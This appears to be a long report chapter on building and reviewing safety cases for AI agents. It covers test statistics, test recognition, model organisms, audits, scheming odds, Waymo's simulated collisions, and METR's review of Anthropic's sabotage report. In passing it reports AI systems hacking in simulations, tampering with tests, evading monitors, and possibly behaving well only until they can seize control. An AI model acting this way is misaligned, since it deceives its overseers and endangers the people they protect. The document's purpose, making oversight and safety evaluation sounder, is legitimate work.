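Forecasting is hardest when the harm is one that the tests never produced. If each run has the same probability r of failure, independently of the others, the probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The limit is close to 3 ÷ n:

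- After 150 clean runs, it is about 2%.
- To bring it down to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

It is easy to read too much into a published score of 0%. Anthropic tested its models in a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, and none of the eight production models carried out the attack. A variant that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with an error bar from about 26% to 52%, as we would expect from 50 runs. If the production models also had 50 runs each, a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

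Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, a single copy would run for over a million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough.

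Some uses of language models resemble that exception, since testers can generate a million single replies, as OpenAI's replay study showed. Long agent runs are much harder to test in such numbers. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If each run took 20 hours, 10,000 copies of the model running at once would need about eight months to complete three million runs, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model.

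A clean record is also weak evidence when the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses a 520-trial benchmark to compare two hypotheses about a model, one with half the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, a clean result is only 1.03 times as likely under the lower rate, while a single failure is 1.95 times as likely under the higher one. A developer who reports 520 clean trials has therefore given almost no evidence that a new safeguard has halved a rare risk.

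### When the number of runs misleads

The formula assumes independent runs, but tests often succeed for the same reasons. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used 9,000 replies per model, all to the same 90 prompts. If none of them had been harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies to those prompts would have been about 1 in 3,000. But if a model's failures depend mainly on which prompt it gets, the relevant sample size is 90, and up to 3.3% of other prompts might produce harmful replies.

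The worst shared cause is a model that recognises the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it recognises the whole batch and behaves well throughout, whatever it would do in real use. Then even a dangerous model has at least a 10% chance of a perfect record. The usual 95% limit requires that chance to be 5% or less, so no number of clean runs can establish such a limit. Salako and Zhao (2022) similarly found, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, that assuming independence can make an assessment of conventional software "extremely optimistic". They worked out limits that allow for doubt about independence, using a nuclear plant's protection system as their example.

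Graders can also miss failures. If a grader catches only half of them, 150 runs without a detected failure give a limit of about 4% instead of 2%. A grader can do much worse. When Anthropic gave one of its monitors the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, apparently because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half with the reasoning removed.

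### Use that the tests did not cover

So far we have assumed that the tests represent real use. Now suppose that 1% of sessions will involve tools or tasks that nobody tested, and that in the worst case all of these sessions fail. After 150 clean runs, the limit on the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 3%. More tests of the old kind can shrink the first term to almost nothing, but the limit will never fall below 1%. As with the range from the logs, the width of this range depends on how many cases went unobserved.

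The table shows how much depends on what the developer assumes about the untested 1%:

| Assumption about untested sessions | Limit after 150 clean runs | Limit after 3 million clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| At most 100 times the limit for tested sessions | 3.0% | 2 in a million |
| At most 10 times the limit for tested sessions | 2.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| No worse than tested sessions | 2.0% | 1 in a million |

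After three million runs, moving from the first row to the second improves the limit by a factor of 5,000, so almost all of the apparent safety comes from an assumed number. "At most 100 times" is a stronger assumption than it may sound, because it means that no untested condition causes failures in more than 1 session in 10,000. Anthropic's experience suggests otherwise. Before the incidents, it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, the simulation described earlier, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs. Even if the auditor's provocation inflated that figure, it is far above 1 in 10,000.

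In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned that a program's reliability in one environment doesn't carry over to another. Engineers can test a bridge with more weight than it will carry in use and infer that it will hold under less. Software has no comparable measure of stress, so Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to calculate how much worse a new environment would be. The same is true of language models, where a small change to a task's wording may matter more than a large increase in its length.

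Extrapolation can help with rare failures within a familiar kind of use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful reply to each of many queries, including those where it is low but not zero. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to predict the average and worst cases among untried queries. The method relies on the new queries coming from the same source as the old ones, so it cannot help with the untested 1%.

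The choice of denominator can hide this problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. After finding a fourth incident, it searched 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower, presumably because most of those records gave the model no chance to reach the internet. A safety case for an agent with open internet access should use the first rate.

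### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much an assessor can conclude from testing without any prior belief about a program. On their formula, a program that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of lasting as long again. An assessor who wants more confidence than that must already have some before testing. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants to conclude that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe that conclusion before the test begins.

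Evidence for such a belief could come from the design of a system or from the developer's record with similar ones. But experts can rarely justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) therefore looked for conclusions that hold when an expert can state only part of a belief, an approach now called conservative Bayesian inference. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe how the assessor gives the probability that the failure rate lies in certain ranges, considers every complete belief that fits those statements, and reports the least favourable result.

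Suppose an assessor can defend only one statement, that the failure rate is 90% likely to be one in a million or less. Here is the probability that the next 10,000 runs will all be clean, calculated with their formula and compared with the answer for an assessor who has no prior belief:

| Clean runs so far | No prior belief | 90% sure of one in a million, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | No answer | 89% |
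| 10,000 | 50% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 99% |

In the worst case for the middle row, the assessor's remaining 10% of doubt falls on a failure rate of about 7 in 100,000. A system with a much higher rate would probably have failed during the tests, and one with a much lower rate would be unlikely to fail in the next 10,000 runs. Salako and Muhammad caution that the least favourable belief differs from one question to another, so a result that is conservative about the next 10,000 runs may not be conservative about other questions.

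The prior belief makes a great difference here, and it needs a basis. If ten earlier systems from the same process had all met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the next one an 11 in 12 chance (92%) of meeting it too. But the developer would have needed millions of clean runs to know that even one earlier model had a failure rate of one in a million. The formula also assumes that the new system is of the same kind as the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

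### When a range is too wide

A range supports a decision if the same choice is right at both ends. Suppose a developer has promised to compensate a company if a missing safeguard would more likely than not have prevented an intrusion. If the probability that the missing banner would have prevented it is 67–100%, the developer should pay. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to 42–100%, which includes values below 50%, so the question is open. Dawid and colleagues sympathise with a judge who has to decide when the best scientific answer is "between 0.4 and 0.8".

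The developer's next step depends on why the range is wide. More reruns could settle the disputes about the banner and the domain record. For the domain record, the range would shrink towards 3–48%, but at the measured rates it would take about 10,000 reruns of each version to get the upper end below 50%. More reruns would not settle the dispute about the logging notice, because the range would be 42–100% even if the rates were known exactly. There, the developer needs an assumption about how the two outcomes are related, or a different question.

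Multiplying the limit by the expected number of sessions gives the number of failures it would allow in future use. A limit of 2% allows up to 200 failures in 10,000 sessions, and a limit of one in a million allows up to 1,000 in a billion. Either limit might be acceptable if a failure means an agent spoils a test file that someone can restore, but both are far too high if a failure could kill people.

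If untested uses make a developer's limit too high, the developer can test them, defend an assumption about them, or take them out of the system's scope, for example by having the software refuse any session that involves an untested tool. If the refusals always work, the worst-case 1% disappears. If they miss one such session in 100, the untested share falls from 1% of all sessions to 0.01%, and the overall limit can't go below one in 10,000 until someone tests the sessions that get through.

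## Claims about conditions that cannot or must not be created

A developer can't exclude every untested condition from a safety case's scope. If the safety case has to show that a model would not seize control of the developer's computers, or of anything larger, it has to cover a real opportunity to do so, which testers can't provide.

### The King Lear problem

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky compares the developer to King Lear, who gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him. They show their contempt once they have it. While Lear held power, both had a reason to please him whatever they felt, so their behaviour told him little about what they would do later. Developers have similar power during testing, when they decide whether to modify a model, shut it down or release it. A model with its own aims might behave well because doing so serves those aims until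 it has a chance to disempower people permanently.

A test is harmless because staff can undo whatever the model does. But this also means that an attempt to seize control would fail and expose the model, so even a model that wanted control would have reason to hold back. The safeguard could therefore change the test's result. Testers could avoid this only by making the model falsely believe it had a real opportunity, which brings all the difficulties of controlling what a model believes.

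Karnofsky also discusses Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on real roads and by working out how the software operated. Both methods are hard to apply to AI models. The equivalent of a road test would be giving a model a real chance to take over, which nobody should do, and engineers can't read a model's weights the way they read engine software.

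A model's behaviour can also change after testing without any plan to deceive. *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to Karnofsky from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical AI that developers have trained to avoid thinking about the shape of the Earth. Once in use, it may work with trigonometry or telescopes, and it eventually comes across some sign that the Earth is round. A safety case that rules out scheming still has to address such changes.

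### Why a condition may be missing

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the basic difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He explains in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that developers have to infer what a model will do with dangerous inputs from what it does with safe ones, and they may not get a second try. He separates inputs that are too dangerous to test from those that are unavailable for other reasons. The "if" part of some claims is also too vague for there to be an answer about what the model would have done.

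| Obstacle | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | The model has a real chance to take over a data centre | Safeguards that make the harm reversible, but they also change the condition |
| Impractical | The model works on one task for eight months | Time and money, which may pay for a few trials but not thousands |
| Not yet possible | The model works in a world where someone has cured cancer | Events after release |
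| Too vague | "If the model had different values" | Saying which values, and how the model would have acquired them |

The claim "it would not seize control if it could" fits more than one row, depending on what "could" means. If it means that this model finds a gap in its safeguards, the condition is dangerous to create. If it means that the model becomes capable enough to defeat the safeguards, the condition doesn't exist yet, and the claim is probably about a different set of weights.

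A condition can also move between rows. Carlsmith points out that a more capable model has dangerous options in more situations, so fewer tests are safe. Staff can chat freely with a modestly persuasive model, but a long chat with an extremely persuasive one might be a risk. However, a model only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, so a developer who can limit those situations has less to prove.

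### Weaker versions of the condition

The obvious substitute is to test smaller opportunities and extrapolate. Suppose testers leave four things unprotected, in increasing order of importance: a colleague's folder, a team's server, the company's release system and the model's own weights. In 1,000 runs of each, the agent misuses its access 4, 2, 1 and 0 times. Testers might infer that the agent becomes more careful as the stakes rise and would almost never misuse a still greater opportunity.

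This extrapolation assumes that the relationship between stakes and behaviour is invariant, in Woodward's sense, beyond the range the testers tried. The relationship could break down at the point where an attempt to take the weights would succeed. A model waiting for that point would leave the weights alone in a test, because taking them would get it caught. Extrapolation is more useful for recklessness, which doesn't depend on the model expecting to get away with anything. If an agent ignores limits whenever they get in the way of its task, testers will probably see it do so when little is at stake.

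Testers can check part of the assumption by using the first three results to predict the fourth before running that test. A bad prediction would show that the method doesn't work even between safe conditions, while a good one would modestly support extrapolating one step further. Carlsmith recommends studying this kind of transition on safe inputs.

Carlsmith also gives an example of a leap that seems reasonable. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. This confidence rests partly on what other people have done. Very many have had the chance to kill a friend, and hardly any have done it. There is no such record of models that could have taken over and didn't. Developers can, however, put a model through far more situations than anyone could arrange for Bob, and Carlsmith expects models to undergo much more testing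 than people do even for the most trusted positions. That would help a good deal with ordinary faults of character, but less with a model that knows what the testers want to see.

### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave and see whether their methods catch it. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals used in laboratory research, such as mice. If an audit can't find a hidden aim that researchers planted, its failure to find one in the developer's model is little evidence that none exists. If it does find planted aims, the developer would like to conclude that it would also find one that arose by accident. This assumes the audit is equally likely to find an aim however the model acquired it.

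Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that how well some auditing tools work depends on how the model organism was trained, even when the planted behaviour is equally frequent. They took 80 small models that other researchers had trained, by having them copy example answers, to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. This training had also damaged the models. They scored 86% as high as the original model on general conversation, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, much of the damage disappeared.

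They then tried nine tools for discovering the rule. One was the logit lens, which translates a model's activations partway through its computation into likely next words. The logit lens improved most on the organisms that regained the most general ability. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), in which Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in a small model using up to seven training methods. The correlation between an organism's general knowledge and the success of the logit lens was 0.76.

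In these cases, damaged organisms made a tool look worse than it would on a normal model. Organisms can also make a tool look better than it would on a normal model, because narrow training sometimes leaves traces in the activations that reveal the planted behaviour even while the model processes unrelated text. A reviewer therefore can't treat an audit's success rate on organisms as a cautious estimate.

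Wang and colleagues recommend using the gentler method and then averaging the organism's weights with the original model's to undo some of the side effects. This makes organisms more natural by the measures they chose, but it can't show that a habit planted in a model with one or two billion parameters resembles an aim that a far larger model acquired over months of training.

### Internal mechanisms

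A developer who knew enough about how a model works could argue from its design, as an engineer does for a bridge. Suppose researchers find a part of the network that checks whether a command is within the agent's permissions, and the agent runs forbidden commands when they disable this part and stops when they restore it. They then have a reason to expect the agent to stay within its permissions in conditions they never tested.

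But the argument holds only if the same part of the network also controls the model's behaviour in the dangerous condition. Another part might override it only when a takeover is possible, and no safe test would activate that part. Volkswagen's software had a similar structure. Someone who studied only its behaviour in the laboratory could have understood the emissions controls and still missed the code that turned them off.

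Researchers can search for such a part, but how much they learn from a failed search depends on how good their tools are, which they have to measure on model organisms. Karnofsky mentions that a model could also arrange its own internals to mislead them, though he thinks this is considerably harder than behaving deceptively. Carlsmith worries more that very capable models may use concepts people can't follow, or that parts of their computation may have no simpler description. Partial knowledge is still useful, because a suspicion can quickly become a finding once somebody understands the mechanism, as happened with Volkswagen.

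### Ability instead of inclination

An inability argument, such as the one in the cyber template, partly avoids the King Lear problem because testers can measure ability with harmless tasks.

Carlsmith contrasts two sets of experiments on scheming, one about ability and the other about inclination. In the first, Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and often told them that nothing else mattered. Scheming under such instructions shows that a model can scheme, but it is little evidence of what the model would do without them. Greenblatt and colleagues relied mainly on the model's default motivations, so their results are more direct evidence of inclination. An inability argument calls for the first kind of test, in which the developer wants the model to fail even when told to try.

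The inability argument holds only if every route to the harm requires the tested ability and the model does not gain that ability after the test. The first condition could fail if the model persuades an employee to do what it can't do by hacking, and the second could fail if users give it better tools or other models to work with. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, from a MIRI series, criticised Anthropic's 2025 policy for leaving very persuasive models out of its commitments on the grounds that persuasion was not well enough understood. An inability argument should not leave out an ability because nobody knows how to measure it, since the argument depends on covering the routes that matter.

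They also object that several developers' safety frameworks treat a test result as an upper limit on a model's ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out several kinds of argument, including arguments from inability, and concedes that nobody has confidently satisfied many of the assumptions these arguments require. Even so, an inability argument is probably the strongest of these substitutes while a model is clearly too weak to do the harm.

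### How much evidence a 3% doubt requires

A developer can combine these substitutes, but the result still depends heavily on how likely scheming seemed beforehand. For example, one estimate published on an online forum uses a target of at most a 0.25% chance of an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from humanity, over an AI company's lifetime. In one scenario, nearly all the evidence about a very capable model looks favourable, which the estimate puts at only about 15% likely, and an assessor still gives a 3% chance that the model is scheming. The developer would then need further evidence favouring "not scheming" over "scheming" by about 13 to 1 to reach the target.

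The calculation uses odds:

1. A probability of 3% is odds of 3 to 97.
2. A probability of 0.25% is odds of 1 to 399.
3. Evidence divides the odds of scheming by its strength, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the model isn't scheming than if it is. The required strength is (3 ÷ 97) ÷ (1 ÷ 399), or about 12.3. The published figure of 13 is slightly higher than necessary.

Nobody measured the 3%. Changing it changes the answer a great deal:

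| Chance of scheming before the further evidence | Strength needed to reach 0.25% | Chance of scheming after evidence of 13 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 133 to 1 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 44 to 1 | 0.85% |
| 3% | 12.3 to 1 | 0.24% |
| 1% | 4 to 1 | 0.08% |

Serious people have started from the probability in the top row. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a 25% probability of scheming for goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme and that developers train with standard methods. Ryan Greenblatt's *How will we update about scheming?* (2025) also gives about 25%, for the first AIs that could replace top human experts. Both figures are guesses, and they aren't independent, because Carlsmith and Greenblatt know each other's arguments. Another assessor could defend 1% or 60%. Starting from 1% instead of 25% changes the amount of evidence the developer needs by a factor of 33.

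Suppose an audit never raises a false alarm and catches 92% of scheming models. A clean result is then 12.5 times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one (100 ÷ 8), which is just enough to lower the chance of scheming from 3% to the target of 0.25%. If the 92% comes from model organisms trained to scheme, and the audit would catch only 70% of models that scheme without such training, the ratio drops to 3.3 and the chance of scheming falls only to about 0.9%. The safety case would miss its target by a factor of nearly four because it assumed that the detection rate for model organisms applies to other scheming models.

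Adding a second audit may not help. If two audits each catch 72% of scheming models and fail independently, passing both is 12.8 to 1 evidence against scheming. But if every scheming model that passes the first also passes the second, as would happen if those models recognised both tests, the ratio stays at 3.6 to 1, the same as for one audit.

The estimate also treats a scheming model as certain to cause a catastrophe unless something stops it. A developer could therefore keep the 3% figure and show that safeguards would stop at least 11 out of 12 scheming models, since 3% ÷ 12 is 0.25%. This requires another claim about a condition nobody can safely create. The 0.25% limit also has to cover the risks from stolen weights and from people who use AI to seize power. If scheming can account for only half of that limit, the required strength of evidence doubles to about 25 to 1.

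### Does evidence short of the target count?

The same forum post estimates a less than 20% chance that companies will make safety cases this strong if AI that outperforms top experts at all computer-based work arrives within four years. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* justifies such a high standard on the grounds that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Collman and colleagues want developers to quantify the remaining risk, even if the number is a guess, and predict that the beliefs behind those numbers would turn out to be poorly justified.

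*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues from evidence that falls well short of that standard. Its author had expected that models might scheme in training, but found no traces of scheming in the written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 in ordinary training environments. These models included R1-Zero, which had not been under pressure to make its reasoning look harmless. The author suggests that what models learn from human text may be mostly benign.

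This evidence counts, because a scheming model with no reason to censor itself would sometimes write down its plans. If half of such models would have done so visibly, finding no such plans favors the hypothesis that the model is not scheming by 2 to 1, and an assessor who started with a 25% probability of scheming should lower it to about 14%. But the evidence covers only the models observed, so a developer has to repeat the observation for newer ones.

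Evidence that can't bring the risk down to 0.25% should still count. Going from 25% to 3% removes 22 percentage points of risk, eight times as much as going from 3% to 0.25%, and a reduction that large should matter to anyone choosing between two training methods. But a safety case should not treat evidence as meeting the target just because it lowers the risk. A developer who has argued the risk down to 3% should report 3%, along with the starting figure and the strength assigned to each piece of evidence, so that a reviewer can change those inputs.

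### Waymo's simulated collisions

Makers of driverless cars have faced a milder version of this problem. When Waymo tested its cars with a trained operator in the driver's seat, the operator sometimes took over to avoid a possible crash. The company then needed to know what the car would have done alone. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how it answered this for each takeover:

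1. The simulator starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover. It runs the same version of the driving software on the recorded sensor data to work out where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
2. It compares this path with the recorded paths of everyone else on the road. If they don't overlap, it counts no contact.
3. If they do overlap, it replaces the other person's recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve. If the two still touch, it counts a contact and estimates how severe it would have been.

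The second step holds other people's behaviour fixed, and the third lets them react. Because the third step runs only after an overlap, it can remove contacts but can't add any. The model of human reactions also gives a single response each time, whereas a real driver might have been looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues say that some simulated collisions might not have happened and that some takeovers they counted as collision-free might have ended in a collision.

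More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Waymo added the remaining cases to its safety data for about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all from 2019:

| Estimated severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Minor injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Minor injury possible, airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| More serious | 0 | 0 |
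| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 were real contacts that would have been worse without the takeover.

Including the simulated contacts raises the count of airbag crashes over 6.1 million miles from three to eight, and the rate from 0.5 to 1.3 per million miles. The human rate that Waymo now uses for comparison in Phoenix is 1.32, though the comparison is rough because that benchmark reflects a different mix of roads. Without the simulations, the cars would have looked much safer than human drivers, partly because of the skill of Waymo's operators.

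By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. In Phoenix, they had 0.30 airbag crashes per million miles, compared with 1.3 from the 2019 data. This doesn't show that the simulations were too pessimistic, because the software had changed, partly because of what engineers learned from those simulations. A fair check would need many driverless miles with the 2019 software, but the original data included only 65,000. At 1.3 per million, about 0.08 airbag crashes would be expected in that distance. There was one, too few to confirm or refute that rate. No amount of later driving could show whether a particular simulated collision would have happened.

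The later mileage is much better evidence about how often the current cars crash. After 6.1 million miles with no serious crashes, the 95% upper limit on the serious crash rate was about 0.5 per million miles. The human benchmark for Phoenix was 0.10, so Waymo couldn't yet have shown that its cars had fewer serious crashes than people do. Across its cities, the driverless rate of crashes with serious injuries is now 0.01 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so even this record covers only those roads.

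Waymo could check some of its assumptions separately. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains that the company used closed-course tests to see whether its simulations represented the car's performance accurately. Such tests work because the software presumably drives the same way on a test track as on public roads, and with or without an operator in the seat. The reactions Waymo had to guess were other people's, for a few seconds at a time.

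A developer could copy the method for an AI agent by finding every case where staff stopped it and restarting the agent from that point with simulated tools. This would catch an agent that is reckless under supervision but miss one that behaves well only because staff might step in, since they would have no reason to stop it and so there would be no case to simulate. Waymo could also begin with a small number of driverless miles and learn from the one collision in them, but a developer whose model has taken control may have no opportunity to correct the next version.

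## Deciding whether to accept, bound, assume or exclude a claim

Once a reviewer understands a claim and the evidence for it, they have to decide how much of the safety case can rest on that claim. They can accept it, replace it with a bound, keep it as an open assumption or exclude it.

### Reaching a verdict

The reviewer can put five questions to each restated claim, in this order:

1. Does the conclusion need the claim? Cross it out and read the argument again. If the conclusion is as well supported as before, exclude the claim.
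2. Could any evidence change it? Ask the writer to name a result that would make them withdraw it. If they can't, exclude it.
3. Did testers set up the condition and check that it held? If so, accept the claim for the range of conditions they tested, with the measured rate and its margin of error.
4. Does the evidence support only a limit? If so, replace the claim with that limit and see whether the conclusion still follows at the worst value.
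5. Is there indirect support, such as results from a weaker version of the condition? If so, keep the claim as an assumption, state it next to the conclusion, and give it an owner and a trigger for review.

If a claim has no support but someone could gather some, the developer should gather it. Until then, the argument has to hold even if the claim is false.

Few claims fail the second question, because a claim fails only if its writer would keep it whatever happened, for instance by blaming every bad result on a faulty test. Nobody can safely test the claim that an agent wouldn't seize control of a data centre, but an audit could still provide evidence against it by uncovering a hidden aim. A developer who skips the check in the third question may have to retract the claim later, as Anthropic did with its July explanation of the hacking incidents.

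A trigger is an event that should lead the owner to review the assumption. The owner is a named person who watches for the trigger and has the authority to suspend the system. Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example of most of this. It lists the claims its argument depends on and, next to each, a circumstance that would undermine it. One claim was that the safeguards would still work on later models. Anthropic said it would doubt this if a new model scored above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main one. Opus 4.6 scored 18% when a monitor could read its reasoning.

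That is a good trigger, because anyone can tell whether it has happened and it should happen before any harm. Another of Anthropic's triggers was that an audited model attempts an "unexpected and egregiously misaligned action". That trigger might come too late. The list also doesn't say who is responsible for each claim.

### Grave risks and empty comfort

Excluding a claim removes a reason to believe the system is safe, but the hazard remains. If a developer strikes out "the agent would not seize control" and never mentions seizing control again, readers of the safety case will learn only about other hazards, such as spoiled test files and deleted records. Developers should therefore list hazards separately from the claims, for example in the hazard log that Feakins and colleagues recommend. If no remaining claim addresses a hazard, developers have to say so in the conclusion.

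The burden of proof is on the developer, so a possible harm can stay on the list without proof. A reviewer who excludes the claim that the agent would not seize control therefore doesn't have to exclude "the agent might seize control" as well, even if the two are equally hard to test.

The opposite mistake is to list any reassuring claim as an assumption. A developer could write "the agent has no hidden aims", name the safety team as owner and give "evidence of hidden aims" as the trigger. An agent that hid its aims well would never set off that trigger. A better trigger would be the developer's audit missing more than one in ten of the aims that researchers have planted in a similar model, because the developer can measure that every month.

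Even a good trigger offers no protection if the assumption is already false and the first failure is irreversible, so the safety case shouldn't rest on the assumption alone. The developer should add a safeguard that would work even if the assumption were false, or withhold the access that makes the harm possible. This will sometimes keep a harmless system from doing useful work, but that loss is more acceptable than irreversible harm because the developer can reduce it by finding better evidence.

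### A safety case with six claims

Suppose a software company wants a coding agent to fix bugs in its billing software. The agent would work unattended for three months, or about 10,000 sessions. It could edit code, change the live customer database and publish updates to customers. In the draft safety case, the company concludes that the agent will do no serious damage, meaning that it will not permanently lose customer records or publish an update with a hidden flaw. The draft rests on six claims. All the results are invented:

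| | Claim in the draft | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent will tamper with tests in under 2% of sessions | 10 of 1,000 sessions on real work, with the logging notice and the monitor on | Accept |
| 2 | If the monitor fails, the session stops | Engineers switched the monitor off in 300 sessions, and all of them stopped | Accept |
| 3 | The agent never deletes customer records | No deletions in 3,000 sessions on a copy of the database | Replace with a bound: at most 1 session in 1,000 |
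| 4 | The agent will not hide a flaw in an update | Reviewers found none in the same 3,000 sessions, and an audit found no hidden aims | Assume |
| 5 | The notice would have prevented the tampering in March | Reruns with and without the notice | Exclude: the conclusion does not need it |
| 6 | Whatever it does in tests, the agent wants what is best for the company | None | Exclude: no result would change it |

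For claim 1, 10 cases in 1,000 sessions are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, which is under 2%. Claim 4 does not warrant a bound like claim 3's. Anyone can count deleted records, but a reviewer can overlook a hidden flaw, and an agent that meant to hide one might have waited for the live system.

Dropping claim 5 doesn't affect the conclusion, because the conclusion is about future sessions and claim 1 already gives the rate with the notice in place. The company may still want to discuss claim 5 in its report on the March incident.

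Dropping claim 6 matters much more, even though the claim sounds unimportant. It was the company's only reason to expect good behaviour in situations the tests didn't cover. Without it, the company can say at most: "The agent will tamper with tests in under 2% of sessions. It may delete customer records in up to 10 of the 10,000 sessions. We assume, but have not shown, that it will not hide a flaw in an update." This is much weaker than "no serious damage", and it doesn't justify letting the agent publish updates unattended.

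### Making the conclusion sound again

The company can now change the system instead of the claim's wording. It could give the agent a copy of the database and save a backup before each change. The agent might still delete records in 1 session in 1,000, but staff could restore them. The company can test this by deleting records on purpose and timing the recovery.

It could also take away the agent's permission to publish and have a person review every update. This adds a claim about how often reviewers miss flaws, which the company can test. Suppose engineers slip 60 flawed updates into the queue and the reviewers miss 3 of them. The true miss rate could be as high as 12%. The share of the agent's hidden flaws that reach customers would then fall from 100% to at most about 12%, if the agent is no better at hiding flaws than the engineers are. To check that condition, the company should tell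 the agent to write some of the flawed updates.

Claim 4 is still an assumption, but less depends on it. The entry in the safety case might read:

- Assumption: the agent will rarely or never hide a flaw in an update.
- Owner: the head of engineering, who can suspend the agent without asking anyone.
- Triggers: a new version of the model, a flaw that the agent's own notes conceal, or more than 6 misses when engineers repeat the test with 60 flawed updates each month.
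- Expires: after three months.

The company should also work out what happens if the assumption is wrong. Even if reviewers had caught every flaw in the 3,000 test sessions, those results couldn't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate the agent would hide about 10 flaws in three months, and about one would get past the reviewers. A billing company might accept that risk and refund the customers, but a pacemaker manufacturer shouldn't accept it and could limit the agent to internal tools that never reach a patient.

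The new conclusion is that, with a person reviewing every update, the agent will tamper with tests in under 2% of sessions, staff can restore any records it deletes, and a hidden flaw will reach customers only if the agent writes one and a reviewer misses it. This conclusion is less impressive than the draft's, but it gives the company a much better reason to go ahead.

### How METR judged Anthropic's claims

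METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments claim by claim. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But METR thought that several supporting claims were weak, and these depended on behaviour that nobody had observed:

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Unobserved behaviour | METR's objection |
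|---|---|---|
| It is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment | What it would have shown testers if it had such goals | The evidence doesn't add up to strong support |
| Newly generated scenarios largely keep the tests from misleading | What it would do if it didn't recognise the scenarios as artificial | Anthropic should measure how often the model recognises tests and how this affects it |
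| It can't plan complex sabotage without visible reasoning | What it could do after training aimed at hiding its reasoning | Anthropic made no direct measurements with the strongest methods |
| It could not replace an entry-level researcher within three months | What it could do with better tools | A small staff survey wouldn't reliably detect such abilities |

METR marked its agreement with the first of these claims as "Uncertain". It agreed with the third overall, although its own early results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was turned off. Anthropic had considered eight routes to sabotage. METR found the arguments on three of them weaker because they relied on the alignment assessment, Anthropic's set of tests for misaligned goals. These three routes were doing subtly poor safety research, poisoning the training data of later models,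 and misleading governments.

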